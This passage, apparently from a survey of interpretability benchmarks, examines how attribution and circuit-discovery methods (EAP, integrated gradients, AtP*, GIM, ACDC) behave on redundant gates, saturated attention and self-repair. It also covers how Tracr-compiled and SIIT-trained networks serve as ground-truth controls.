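The Shapley value has its own drawbacks as a basis for labels. Computing it exactly requires the output for every subset of components, and the number of subsets doubles with each added component. Scores also shrink as a gate grows, because each input to an $n$-way AND or OR gate gets $1/n$. Ten redundant components would score 0.1 each, and a cut-off of 0.2 would remove them all.

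Integrated gradients match the Shapley value closely in the first four rows of the table. The first three rows match because the two agree exactly whenever the output is linear in each component separately. Otherwise they can differ. For example, the function $a^2b$ has the same values as AND when $a$ and $b$ are 0 or 1, so its Shapley values are still 0.5 and 0.5, but integrated gradients at the five midpoints give 0.66 to $a$ and 0.33 to $b$. The integrated-gradients score depends on how the network behaves at values between 0 and 1 that real inputs may never produce, so EAP-IG can give different results for two networks that implement the same planted program.

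The name "integrated gradients" also covers two estimands. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use a version that moves one node at a time from its corrupt to its clean value while the rest of the network runs on the clean input. Because $b$ stays at 1, this version gives $a$ a score of 1 on the AND circuit and 0 on the OR circuit. It approximates the noising effect, whereas the version that moves everything together approximates something closer to the Shapley value. If a control includes AND or OR gates, the designer has to say which version each method uses.

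Labels that require a large Shapley value would favour EAP-IG, just as labels that require a large noising effect favour EAP on AND gates. A fairer rule is to count a component as a member whenever its Shapley value is nonzero. This rule marks both inputs of an AND or OR gate as members, as structural labels would, but it misses components whose positive and negative contributions cancel.

### How complete search methods handle the gates

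The table does not apply directly to ACDC and mask learning, because they do not score components one at a time. Conmy and colleagues tested both, along with the gradient-based ranking HISP, on an OR gate planted in a small transformer, where two heads each write the value 1 and a non-linear step combines them. With zero ablation, ACDC recovered one of the two heads. Subnetwork probing, the mask-learning method, also recovered one, plus several unnecessary nodes. HISP recovered neither head and included an unnecessary input node.

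*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a general account of these results. When the methods use noising, as most do, all three families recover every input of AND and additive gates. On OR gates, EAP recovers none of the inputs. ACDC and mask learning recover only some, just as they keep only one of two parallel chains. With denoising, the methods recover every input of OR gates but only some or none of the inputs of AND gates.

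Chen and colleagues therefore propose running each method in both directions and combining the results. They assume that the gate connects directly to the output, and the combined method can miss components when gates feed into other gates. Consider $(a \text{ AND } b) \text{ OR } c$, with all three components equal to 1 on the clean input. Corrupting $a$ changes nothing because $c$ keeps the output at 1. Restoring $a$ in the corrupt run changes nothing because $b$ is still 0. Noising, denoising and the gradient at the clean point all give $a$ a score of zero. Its Shapley value is 1/6, and integrated gradients at the five midpoints give 0.17. So if a designer plants gates in several layers, a component can score zero under patching in both directions and still get a small positive score from EAP-IG.

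Chen and colleagues also looked for the gates in GPT-2 small. For the indirect-object task, they labelled an edge AND if only the noising search found it, OR if only the denoising search did, and additive if both did. Removing one OR edge had little effect on the output, although this partly follows from how they selected those edges. Comparing the removal of one edge with the removal of two is more informative. The second removal added little damage for AND gates but considerable damage for additive gates. The OR edges into a given component nearly always came from heads with the same function, whereas AND gates tended to combine heads with different functions.

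Redundancy also makes some methods less repeatable. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges that differed between each pair. For indirect-object circuits of 5,000 edges, moving from noising alone to the combined search reduced the average difference by about 510 edges for edge pruning, 127 for ACDC and 15 for EAP. EAP's circuits differed less to begin with because EAP consistently leaves out OR edges. A control with many OR gates could therefore make EAP look more stable than ACDC only because EAP misses the same edges every time.

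A designer cannot learn from these experiments how common each type of gate is in a real model, because the measured proportions depend on the method. ACDC found about equal numbers of the three types, while mask learning found far more additive edges than AND or OR edges. Copying either method's proportions into a control would copy that method's bias.

### Saturated attention

Attention heads use the softmax function to turn scores into weights that add up to 1. If one position's score is much higher than the rest, its weight is close to 1 and a small change in the score hardly moves it. Suppose a head chooses between two positions, and the relevant position's score is 6 points higher than the other's on the clean input and 6 points lower on the corrupt input. Its weight falls from 0.998 to 0.002. The slope at the clean point is 0.0025, so a linear estimate gives a change of 0.0025 × 12,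 or 0.03, which is about 34 times too small. Any planted head that attends almost entirely to one position on the clean input has a similarly small slope there.

Kramár and colleagues identified this in 2024 as one of two main reasons why attribution patching, the node-level version of EAP, misses important components. They compared its estimates with exact noising effects in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, scoring each head's queries, keys, values and output separately. On the Barcelona and Beijing prompts, many of the missed components were queries and keys, which determine which positions a head attends to, and corrupting them changed the attention weights a lot.

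Their improved method, AtP\*, recomputes this one step exactly. It combines the corrupt queries with the clean keys (or the reverse), runs the softmax to get the new attention weights, and applies the linear approximation only from that point on. Doing this for all the queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes. In the two-position example, it would find the full change in weight. But AtP\* corrects only for the softmax and has no special treatment for the same flat curve planted in an MLP layer. A control with saturated attention therefore gives AtP\* an advantage over EAP that a control with saturated MLPs does not.

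Training can cause a related problem. If a network trained to follow a chosen circuit ends up with very small gradients, EAP's scores will be small even where patching has a large effect.

### Backup components and self-repair

Wang and colleagues found that backup heads copy the name when the main heads are missing. This behaviour resembles an OR gate, except that the two components are not interchangeable. A simple model has a main component $a$, a backup $c = b(1-a)$ and an output of $a + c$. On the clean input $a$ is 1, so the backup stays at 0. Corrupting $a$ switches the backup on and the output remains 1, so the main component gets a noising score of zero even though it produced the entire output in the clean run.

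In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for the indirect-object task in GPT-2. The backup heads had a noising effect of 0.74, and the main heads they replace had 0.14. When the researchers held some downstream components at their clean values during patching, so that these could not compensate, the order reversed, with 1.16 for the main heads and 0.60 for the backups. In the simple model, the same method holds $c$ at 0 while corrupting $a$, which lowers the output from 1 to 0 and gives $a$ full credit.

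Researchers usually don't know which components to hold fixed, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues average the effect over many sets of patched and fixed components. This average is another estimand, loosely related to the Shapley value, and their method JuntaLearner ranks heads by learning which sets have large effects. JuntaLearner scored higher than EAP-IG and other baselines on tests that included how much a model's performance drops when its circuit is corrupted. But JuntaLearner usually trains on a version of that same measure, so the comparison is circular in the same way as testing mask learning by faithfulness. A planted backup with known labels would be a more independent test.

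Redundancy also occurs inside a single attention head. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, describe a head with attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions that hold the values 1, 1 and 0. Removing either of the first two scores moves its weight to the other position, which holds the same value, so the output does not change. Removing both does change it. They call this attention self-repair and show that the gradient vanishes too. If $s_k$ is the attention weight on position $k$ and $g_k$ is the slope of the output $z$ with respect to that weight, then the slope with respect to the attention score $a_j$ is

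$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

Positions that hold the same information have equal $g$, so their terms cancel, while positions with different information have weights close to zero.

Edin and colleagues found self-repair in every input they tested, on average 65 to 1,200 times per input depending on the model and dataset. These counts depend on cut-offs they chose to make the cases countable. Their patching results still support the general claim, because in the cases they identified, removing the two largest scores together consistently had a greater effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

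AtP\* recomputes the softmax, but that does not help here. In the three-position example, the weights change from 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to 0, 1 and 0, but the estimated effect is still zero because the first two positions matter equally. A planted attention head can therefore produce either a saturation problem, which AtP\* solves, or a redundancy problem, which it does not solve. The designer chooses between them by putting the information in one position or in several.

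### Effects that cancel

Kramár and colleagues' second explanation for missed components is cancellation. A component can raise the output directly and lower it indirectly through later components. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, for a total of 0.05. If a linear approximation overstates the indirect effect by 5%, the estimated total is 0.0025, which is 20 times too small. The error of 0.0475 is small compared with either effect but almost as large as the true total.

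AtP\* handles this cancellation with a step called GradDrop, which blocks the gradient through one layer, recomputes all the scores, repeats this for every layer and averages the absolute values. Blocking the layer that carries the negative effect leaves the positive one visible. GradDrop needs one backward pass per layer. In Pythia-12B, two of the three MLP neurons with the largest misses that GradDrop corrected had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, as cancellation would predict. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes. Kramár and colleagues also found that cancellation varies from prompt to prompt, which makes GradDrop less useful when they average over many prompts. A control that tests a single prompt pair will therefore tend to make GradDrop look more useful than it is over many prompts.

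How a control judges GradDrop also depends on the labels. In the simple backup model, the main component's direct effect of 1 and its indirect effect of −1 cancel exactly. GradDrop gives it a positive score because one of its passes blocks the backup. With structural labels this is a correct detection, but with labels from noising effects it is a false positive. (Whether the evaluator ranks signed or absolute scores matters for the same reason.)

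### Corrections to attribution patching and their measured errors

Work from 2025 and 2026 tries to correct attribution patching more generally, and the corrections differ in which estimand they aim at.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add a second-order term. If patching changes an activation by $\delta$, and $M$ is the output metric, they estimate the effect as

$$\nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

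where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope itself changes. The extra term takes one more backward pass for each component. For large changes they divide $\delta$ into several steps and apply the correction at each.

They report the error on the five heads with the largest exact patching effects, as a percentage of the range of the true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, one head at a time | GIM |
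|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 54.7 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 34.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too costly | 30.6 |

The correction helps greatly on some tasks and little on others. On factual recall, the error stays above 40% in Gemma-2-2B whichever method Zhang and Wang use. On Pythia-410M, the one-step correction more than doubles the error, because the patch is too large for a second-order approximation and the estimate overshoots. They describe reductions of 72–90% for attention heads, but in their main comparison the one-step correction achieves this on only one of 14 combinations of model and task.

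Whether this correction would succeed depends on the planted computation. AND and OR are linear in $a$, so the extra term is zero and the scores stay at their noising values, 1 for AND and 0 for OR. On the saturating function, the second derivative at the clean point is also zero, so the one-step correction still gives an effect of zero, while the five-step version gives 0.93. On the sharp threshold, one of the five steps starts exactly at 0.6, and the five-step version gives 5. The one-step correction would be exact on a gentler curve, such as $1-(1-a)^2$.

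Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on a single prompt, attribution patching's errors have the same sign for many components. Their method, Guided-AP, patches a small representative sample of components exactly and adds their median error to every estimate it has not checked. It uses its remaining exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates. On MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17–26% compared with spending the same time only on checking the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. Using the median error of the largest components instead was worse than no correction in eight of nine settings.

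The method can also reuse a component's error from earlier prompts. For factual recall this reduced the error in average effects by 75–79%, but for the indirect-object task in Qwen2.5-7B it increased the error by 52%.

A planted control could easily misrepresent Guided-AP. If the circuit is small and everything outside it has no effect, most components have zero error, so the median error is zero and the correction does nothing. In a real network, where small errors of the same sign are widespread, the correction can reduce them. Adding the same amount to every unchecked estimate also leaves their signed order unchanged, so a ranking score such as AUROC may not reflect an improvement in accuracy. And if the labels come from exact patching, the method's exact measurements give it some of the labels directly.

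AtP\*, the second-order correction and Guided-AP all take single-component patching as the truth. By that standard, giving zero to both inputs of an OR gate is correct. GIM, the method that Edin and colleagues propose, aims instead at the effect of changing several interacting components together. It keeps EAP's formula but changes the backward pass in three ways:

- It recomputes the softmax with flatter weights, so that the gradient survives when several positions hold the same information.
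- It treats the scaling factor in layer normalisation as fixed. Otherwise, removing one component makes the network amplify the others, which hides part of the loss.
- It halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities. If the same input feeds both, the ordinary gradient counts its effect twice.

If the designer builds an AND gate from one of these multiplications, the halving gives each input a score of 0.5, which equals its Shapley value and is half its noising effect.

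Whether GIM looks good depends heavily on the test. On the MIB benchmark it averaged 2.13 on a score that summarises how well circuits of different sizes preserve the behaviour, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for EAP. On a second score, which penalises circuits for exceeding the full model's performance, it was about level with EAP-IG. Zhang and Wang compared GIM with exact single-head effects and found it worse than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. They attribute the difference to edge-level and component-level accuracy being separate goals. Another likely reason is that GIM aims to estimate joint effects, which differ from individual effects when components interact. Edin and colleagues say that the right choice depends on the causal question, and that GIM assumes all interacting attention scores change together.

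RelP replaces each non-linear step with a linear one fixed at its current value. Arora and colleagues found that it beat integrated gradients in almost all their settings on a subject-verb agreement task in Llama 3.1 8B, using one backward pass instead of ten. Their version treats attention weights as fixed, so it gives queries and keys no credit, even when the planted circuit works by changing where a head attends. If the head always attends to the same place and only the copied content changes, fixing the attention weights does not make RelP less accurate.

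### Node boundaries and the output metric

The designer can change how curved a planted computation appears, without changing the network, by choosing which value to treat as the node. An MLP neuron applies a non-linear activation function to its input. A gradient method has to approximate that function's curve if the node is the neuron's value before the function, but not if it is the value after. Zhang and Wang's one-step correction reduced the error by 56–67% for values before the activation function but by only 2–7% for values after it, where little curvature was left to correct. Kramár and colleagues chose the value after the function and note that this helps attribution patching but makes no difference to exact patching.

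The output metric also affects which estimator looks good. Kramár and colleagues used the log probability of the right answer, and noted that the more common logit difference might favour attribution patching because it is linear in the network's final scores. Planting a linear circuit and scoring it by logit difference removes nearly all the nonlinearity that could distinguish EAP from its corrected versions.

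Most of the difficulty of a planted edge comes from layers after the component it feeds into, so a designer cannot judge it from that component alone. Zhang and Wang compared the curvature of individual MLP neurons with the curvature of the whole network's response to changing them. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. The same planted gate can therefore be easy for EAP in one host network and hard in another.

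## Compiling a program into the weights

The most direct way to plant a circuit is to write the computation as a program and compile it into a transformer's weights. The network is never trained, so the designer knows what each component computes and which values it reads. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár et al., 2023) introduced the compiler that produced both X-Proportion and Reverse. Compiled networks are easy to label, but they differ so much from trained ones that many methods score perfectly on them, and some of the differences favour particular methods.

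### How Tracr builds a transformer

Tracr compiles programs written in RASP, a small language that Gail Weiss and colleagues designed in 2021 to describe what transformers compute. RASP has two types of variables. A sequence variable has one value per token position, and a selector is a grid of yes-or-no entries that records which positions each position reads from. The built-in sequence variables `tokens` and `indices` hold the input and the position numbers. An elementwise operation changes each value separately, for example by tripling it. To move information between positions, a program uses `select` and `aggregate`. `select` builds a selector by applying a yes-or-no rule to every pair of positions. For each position, `aggregate` then averages the values at the positions selected for it.

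The compiler works in six steps:

1. It traces the program into a graph with one node per operation.
2. It lists the values each sequence variable can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the input length are finite.
3. It turns each elementwise operation into an MLP and each select-aggregate pair into an attention head. The `select` rule determines the query and key weights (where the head looks), and `aggregate` determines the value and output weights (what it copies).
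4. It assigns these components to layers so that each comes after the ones it depends on.
5. It gives each sequence variable its own directions in the residual stream, at right angles to all the others, and reserves them for that variable throughout the network.
6. It fills in the weight matrices.

A categorical variable gets one direction for each of its values, and a numerical variable gets a single direction. MLPs that map categories to categories work as lookup tables, while those with numerical inputs use piecewise linear approximations. Attention heads accept only categorical inputs. The finished network is a standard transformer without layer normalisation.

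### From a three-line program to a circuit

The program behind X-Proportion computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

```
is_x    = (tokens == "x")
so_far  = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac    = aggregate(so_far, is_x)
```

For the input "x a c x", `is_x` is 1, 0, 0, 1. At each position, the selector picks out that position and those before it, so the averages are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

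Lindner and colleagues' compiled version has a residual stream with 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, including the tokens, the position codes and a constant `one`, which equals 1 and supplies biases. The other two hold `is_x`, which MLP 0 computes, and the final fraction, which head 1.0 computes. The first attention layer and the last MLP are no-ops, meaning that they write nothing to the residual stream. They are there only because each layer of the transformer must have both attention and an MLP.

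The labels follow directly from this design. With one head per attention layer, the computation graph has six nodes (input, two heads, two MLPs and output) and 15 edges. Four edges belong to the circuit under zero ablation, and three under resample ablation, which leaves out the positional edge. Of the 11 edges that are never members, nine start or end at a no-op. The other two carry the input and `is_x` straight to the output, which reads only the fraction. All 11 therefore have an effect of exactly zero under zero, mean and resample ablation. (Conmy and colleagues divide the heads more finely and count 10 circuit edges for this network and 15 for Reverse.)

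### Why perfect scores tell a designer little

Methods other than the three that Miller and colleagues tested with matching labels have also scored perfectly on compiled networks. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, used edge pruning to recover the X-Proportion and Reverse circuits exactly. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) reports that a mask-learning method found every neuron in the circuits of four compiled string functions (copy, echo, reverse and swap). *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports an AUROC of 1.0 on four compiled programs for a method that ranks attention heads by patterns in their activity, without patching.

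In the 15-edge graph, for example, exact patching, EAP and EAP-IG all give the 11 non-members a score of exactly zero, so any of them achieves an AUROC of 1 if it gives every member some non-zero score. A method could overestimate one member's effect tenfold and underestimate another's by the same factor without changing its AUROC. The AUROC falls only if the method scores a member at zero. Missing one of the four members lowers it to 0.875, counting ties as half. In a trained network, non-members have small effects and the estimates of those effects contain errors, so a non-member can rank above a weak member.

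The networks are also very small. If a designer scores nodes rather than edges, the fraction network has only four components to rank, two of them members, so a random ranking puts both members on top one time in six. Lindner and colleagues' program for sorting distinct numbers uses three of its four components, so a random ranking is perfect one time in four. Researchers also keep reusing the same few programs, especially Reverse, so the perfect scores are not independent successes.

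Tuning makes the results harder to interpret. Bhaskar and colleagues trained their masks for 720 steps on X-Proportion, with a target of removing 92% of edges. For Reverse they used 6,000 steps and a target of 102%, which is unreachable but keeps pushing the masks to prune. They note that it was easy to prune too little or too much on Reverse until they trained for longer. They also set removed edges to zero, whereas on GPT-2 they used values from corrupt inputs. Their results show that edge pruning can find these circuits with suitable settings, but not that someone who didn't already know the circuits would choose those settings.

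Methods that tie on compiled networks can differ widely on trained ones. Edge pruning and ACDC show no gap on the compiled networks X-Proportion and Reverse. But when Bhaskar and colleagues removed 96.6% of GPT-2 small's edges for the indirect-object task, using 200 examples, the KL divergence from the full model was 0.25 for edge pruning, 0.92 for ACDC and 3.47 for EAP. Edge pruning trains on this divergence, so the comparison favours it.

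### Properties that tilt the comparison

Gupta and colleagues point out that most weights and activations in Tracr's networks are zero and that none of their variables are in superposition. Superposition means storing more variables than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap, and many researchers believe that trained networks do this. These and other properties of compiled networks help some methods more than others:

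| Property | Methods it helps | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Most weights and activations are zero | Mask learning | The true circuit is as sparse as the penalty assumes |
| No superposition | Methods that score single neurons, and zero ablation | Each direction holds one variable, so removing it leaves the others intact |
| Unused components are exactly inert | ACDC, gradient methods and rankings by activity | Any ACDC threshold above zero discards them, gradient estimates for them have no error, and only used components are active |
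| Constants, such as position codes | Zero ablation, if the labels include them | Resampling replaces a constant with the same value |
| Sharp attention and lookup tables | Exact patching and ACDC over EAP | The slope at the clean input can be close to zero |
| Each variable is computed only once | Noising methods | No backup component hides the effect of a removal |
| No layer normalisation | EAP over GIM | One of GIM's three corrections has nothing to correct |

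The last three rows follow from how Tracr builds a network, and their size varies with the program. For example, a selector must put nearly all of a head's attention on the selected positions, so the softmax saturates whenever the program selects some positions and excludes others. A designer can also write redundancy into the program, although the usual examples have none.

Lindner and colleagues advise treating success on compiled networks as a minimum requirement rather than a full validation. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) argue in *TracrBench* that a method that works on trained networks should also work on compiled ones, but that the reverse may not hold. They conclude that compiled networks are suitable for testing methods but not for developing them.

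A method can fail on a compiled network for reasons that matter less in trained networks, so the second half of this argument is too strong. Resampling misses the positional edge in X-Proportion, however well the method works elsewhere. The sparse-autoencoder method normally compares inputs that need the circuit with inputs that do not. A compiled network performs only one task, so every input uses its circuit, and the method's developers had to simulate the comparison. A designer who sees a low score on a compiled network should therefore look for a mismatch of this kind before counting the score against the method.

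### Compressing the residual stream

Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by squeezing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They trained a single matrix $W$ that maps the original $D$ dimensions to a smaller number $d$. Every component writes to the stream through $W$ and reads from it through the transpose of $W$, and all other weights stay fixed. The training loss is the average over inputs of

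$$\text{loss}\big(f(x), \hat f_W(x)\big) + \sum_i \big(h_i(x) - \hat h_{W,i}(x)\big)^2$$

where $f$ and $h_i$ are the final output and layer outputs of the original network, and the versions with hats belong to the compressed one. The second term pushes the compressed network to compute the answer in the same way as the original.

The fraction network worked about as well with six dimensions as with 14. Lindner and colleagues examined an eight-dimensional version and found that it had dropped the directions for the irrelevant tokens "a", "b" and "c". Its position codes overlapped, and the directions for `is_x` and the token "x", which carry nearly the same information, partly overlapped. Compression can thus produce superposition in a network whose variables the designer knows.

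Compression does not make the unused components active. A head or MLP whose weights are all zero outputs zero for any input, and $W$ maps zero to zero. Gupta and colleagues note that the all-zero components remain in the compressed network. In the 15-edge graph, the nine non-member edges that touch a no-op still have no effect. The other two non-member edges can now have a small effect, because variable $i$ leaks into variable $j$ by the dot product $w_i \cdot w_j$ of their rows in $W$. But `is_x` and the fraction mostly kept separate dimensions in the eight-dimensional version, so this leak may be slight.

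Compression can also make the labels less certain. The compressed sorting network was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. The original stores each token's target position as a category, with one direction per position, whereas the compressed network seems to store it as a single number. Lindner and colleagues concluded that the compiler's annotations were no longer an exact ground truth. Such a change invalidates labels that depend on how a variable is stored, though labels for whole heads and MLPs may still be correct.

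Another possible remedy is to compile a second program into the same network, using directions that don't affect the output. The extra components would be active, so they would expose a method that measures activity instead of importance. But their effect on the output would still be exactly zero, so patching and EAP would score them as easily as they score the no-ops.

### How compiled circuits differ from discovered ones

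Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, examined six circuits that others had used as answer keys, two compiled and four found in trained models. They devised a strict statistical test for each of three properties:

- Preservation: the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half of the inputs.
- Localization: once the circuit is knocked out, the performance of what remains should be statistically independent of the full model's performance.
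- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant edge. To get irrelevant edges for comparison, they added random paths to the circuit and removed edges from those.

| Circuit | Preservation | Localization | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Proportion (compiled) | Holds by design | Pass | Pass |
| Reverse (compiled) | Holds by design | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
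| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (choosing a later year) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Python docstrings | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

The discovered circuits usually did worse than their models, outperforming them on 3% (induction) to 24% (indirect object) of inputs. Shi and colleagues could also remove about half of the edges from the greater-than circuit and about 20% from the indirect-object circuit without making either less faithful. They count the docstring circuit as minimal in their main results, but report in their appendix that fewer than half of its edges differ significantly from random ones.

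The discovered circuits were still far from arbitrary. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% the size of the full model. Knocking out any of the four discovered circuits did more damage than knocking out a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model.

Shi and colleagues take the compiled circuits' results as support for their tests, but these circuits could hardly have failed. They could not run the preservation test because the circuit and the full model perform identically. For localization, they measured performance as the distance from the correct output. A compiled network makes almost no errors, so this distance barely varies and the remaining components have little variation to depend on. A labelled edge can pass the minimality test with almost any measurable effect, because an edge outside a compiled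 circuit can have an effect of exactly zero.

The failures of the discovered circuits are more informative for a designer. In trained models, the network outside the circuit still carries information about the task, and proposed circuits include edges that hardly matter. Compiled networks don't test whether a method can handle these two problems, though it has to handle both.

### Larger test sets and newer compilers

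The TracrBench dataset contains 121 RASP programs and their compiled transformers. Most of the programs use between 3 and 10 RASP functions, though the longest uses 43, and the largest network has 2.7 million parameters. Thurnherr and Scheurer tested each program against an equivalent Python function on 1,000 inputs, then tested the compiled transformer on the same inputs, because Tracr does not convert every working program into equivalent weights. Writing the programs was the bottleneck. In 2024, GPT-4-turbo wrote 57 of 101 correctly, compared with 96% when it could use Python.

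A larger set of programs gives a designer more kinds of computation to plant, but the unused components remain just as inert. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes an attempt to train more ordinary networks to follow 30 of these programs. The final test set included only eight, because 21 of the trained networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour and one program did not compile in time. This selection could favour programs that are easy to learn.

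More recent compilers mostly have other purposes. The survey *The New Compiler Stack* (2026) mentions a 2025 system that combines separately compiled weights to run combined algorithms. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) compiles the calculations of a small trained network into extra layers of a larger language model, and cites projects that compiled a processor and a file system into Qwen models. Most components outside the compiled part of these larger models are trained and active, which would remove the main weakness of Tracr's networks as controls. But an attribution method might identify the compiled layers by their unusual weights alone.

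Other work does not use a compiler. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) converts explanations directly into weights. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), language models write the weights of small game-playing networks. Only 815 of one network's 20,486 weights are non-zero, and some are as large as 1,000, so its units behave like on/off switches. As a control, this network would be extremely sparse and saturated, with slopes near zero almost everywhere.

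*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) avoids part of the ceiling problem by using Tracr to compile two programs that detect an "a" followed by a "b". One uses a single joint rule, and the other combines two separate checks. The compiled networks agree at all 98 positions of the 30 test sequences, so a method that responds only to behaviour cannot tell them apart. The paper tested whether a method could identify the pair of directions that the compiler had assigned to a component. At the components chosen for the main test, none of 500 random pairs did as well as the compiler's pair, but at the two components that write the final output, all 500 did. So even in a fully known network, a test at some components cannot distinguish a right answer from a wrong one. A designer can find these components by scoring random answers before testing any method.

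## Training a network to follow a chosen circuit

A designer can also train a randomly initialised transformer so that chosen heads and MLPs carry out the steps of a chosen program. The resulting weights look much more like those of an ordinary network than Tracr's do. But the labels are accurate only to the extent that the training succeeds, and the training can have side effects, such as very small gradients, that reduce the accuracy of some attribution methods more than others.

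### Interchange intervention training

Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced the basic technique, interchange intervention training (IIT), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021). IIT requires a program, a network, and a mapping that assigns each variable in the program to one or more nodes in the network. An interchange intervention runs a model on a base input but sets one variable to the value it would have on another input, called the source. In a network, this is resample ablation. IIT applies the same intervention to the program and the network, and trains the network to match the program's output.

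Suppose the program adds three numbers by computing $t = a + b$ and then $t + c$, and the designer assigns $t$ to one attention head. On the base input 2, 3, 4 the answer is 9. On the source input 5, 1, 7 the value of $t$ is 6, so using that value in the base run changes the program's answer to 6 + 4 = 10. The network must then also output 10 when the chosen head takes its activation from the source run. It cannot do this if the sum $a + b$ reaches the output through some other head.

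Let $H$ be the program, $N$ the network, $V$ a variable and $\Pi(V)$ the nodes assigned to it. Write $I(M, b, s, V)$ for the output of model $M$ on base input $b$ when $V$ takes its value from source input $s$. The loss is

$$L_{\text{IIT}} = \sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\big(I(H, b, s, V),\; I(N, b, s, \Pi(V))\big)$$

where "Loss" is cross-entropy for tasks with categories as answers and mean squared error for tasks with numbers as answers.

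If this loss reaches zero, the program is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that matching interventions on the two always give matching outputs. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) states this guarantee and adds that different mappings can yield different results. A designer can therefore train the same program under several mappings to check whether a method's score depends on where the circuit is located in the network.

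### Why the training needs a strictness loss

IIT never intervenes on nodes outside the mapping, so these can still affect the output. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a program that computes $3x + 2$ and a three-node network in which only node $A$ belongs to the circuit. Suppose $A$ computes $3x + 2$, $B$ and $C$ compute $x$ and $-x$, and the output is $A + B + C$. On ordinary inputs $B$ and $C$ cancel, so the network is perfectly accurate. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 4, resampling $A$ gives 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, as the program requires, and the IIT loss is zero. But resampling $B$ alone changes the output from 5 to 5 + 4 − 1 = 8. A method that reports $B$ would be marked wrong under the circuit labels, even though the effect it found is real.

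Gupta and colleagues therefore added a strictness loss and called the result strict interchange intervention training (SIIT). It resamples a node $U$ that has no role in the program and penalises any change from the right answer $y_b$:

$$L_{\text{strict}} = \sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\; I(N, b, s, U)\big)$$

A behaviour loss covers ordinary runs without any intervention:

$$L_{\text{behaviour}} = \sum_{b} \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\; N(b)\big)$$

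For each batch, the original algorithm picks a program variable at random, computes the IIT loss and updates the weights. It then picks a random unused node, computes the strictness loss and updates the weights again. Finally, it computes the behaviour loss and makes a third update.

These losses act on nodes, although the benchmark scores methods on edges, but they do constrain some edges indirectly. If the program runs from $A$ to $B$ to $C$, resampling $B$ must have exactly the same effect on the output as in the program, so $C$ can use little information that comes directly from $A$. Edges into unused nodes are less constrained. When a method patches one such edge, the receiving node gets a mixture of clean and corrupt inputs and may take a value it never takes in an unpatched run. The strictness loss doesn't cover such values because it uses only values from unpatched runs.

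### How Gupta and colleagues built InterpBench

InterpBench contains 86 networks. Eighty-five follow Tracr programs, 26 written by GPT-4 and 59 taken from TracrBench. The other follows a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the Tracr-based networks to compare attribution methods and added the remaining 69 afterwards.

Each layer of the program maps onto the same layer in the new network. Gupta and colleagues gave each layer up to four attention heads, where Tracr usually needs one or two, and assigned the program's heads to them at random. The extra heads are known not to belong to the circuit. For the 16 main networks, training continued until interchange intervention accuracy and strict interchange intervention accuracy both reached 100% on held-out inputs. The first is the share of interventions on circuit nodes after which the network and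 the program agree. The second is the share of interventions on unused nodes that leave the answer unchanged. Training usually took one to eight hours on one graphics processor.

The indirect-object network has six layers of four heads. The first step of its circuit finds the position of the repeated name, the second passes on which name to suppress, and the third raises the scores of all the other names. Each step occupies a whole layer, so this network cannot be used to test whether a method can pick the right head within a layer.

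The mapping also specifies which variable each node holds, so it supports labels for a component's role as well as its membership in the circuit. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) traces each component back to the program and labels its role, to test whether language-model agents can explain circuits.

The strictness loss worked well for the intervention it uses. In the 16 main networks, resampling an unused node changed at most 9% of outputs, and in most of the networks it changed none. When Gupta and colleagues trained the same tasks without the strictness loss, several unused nodes had large effects.

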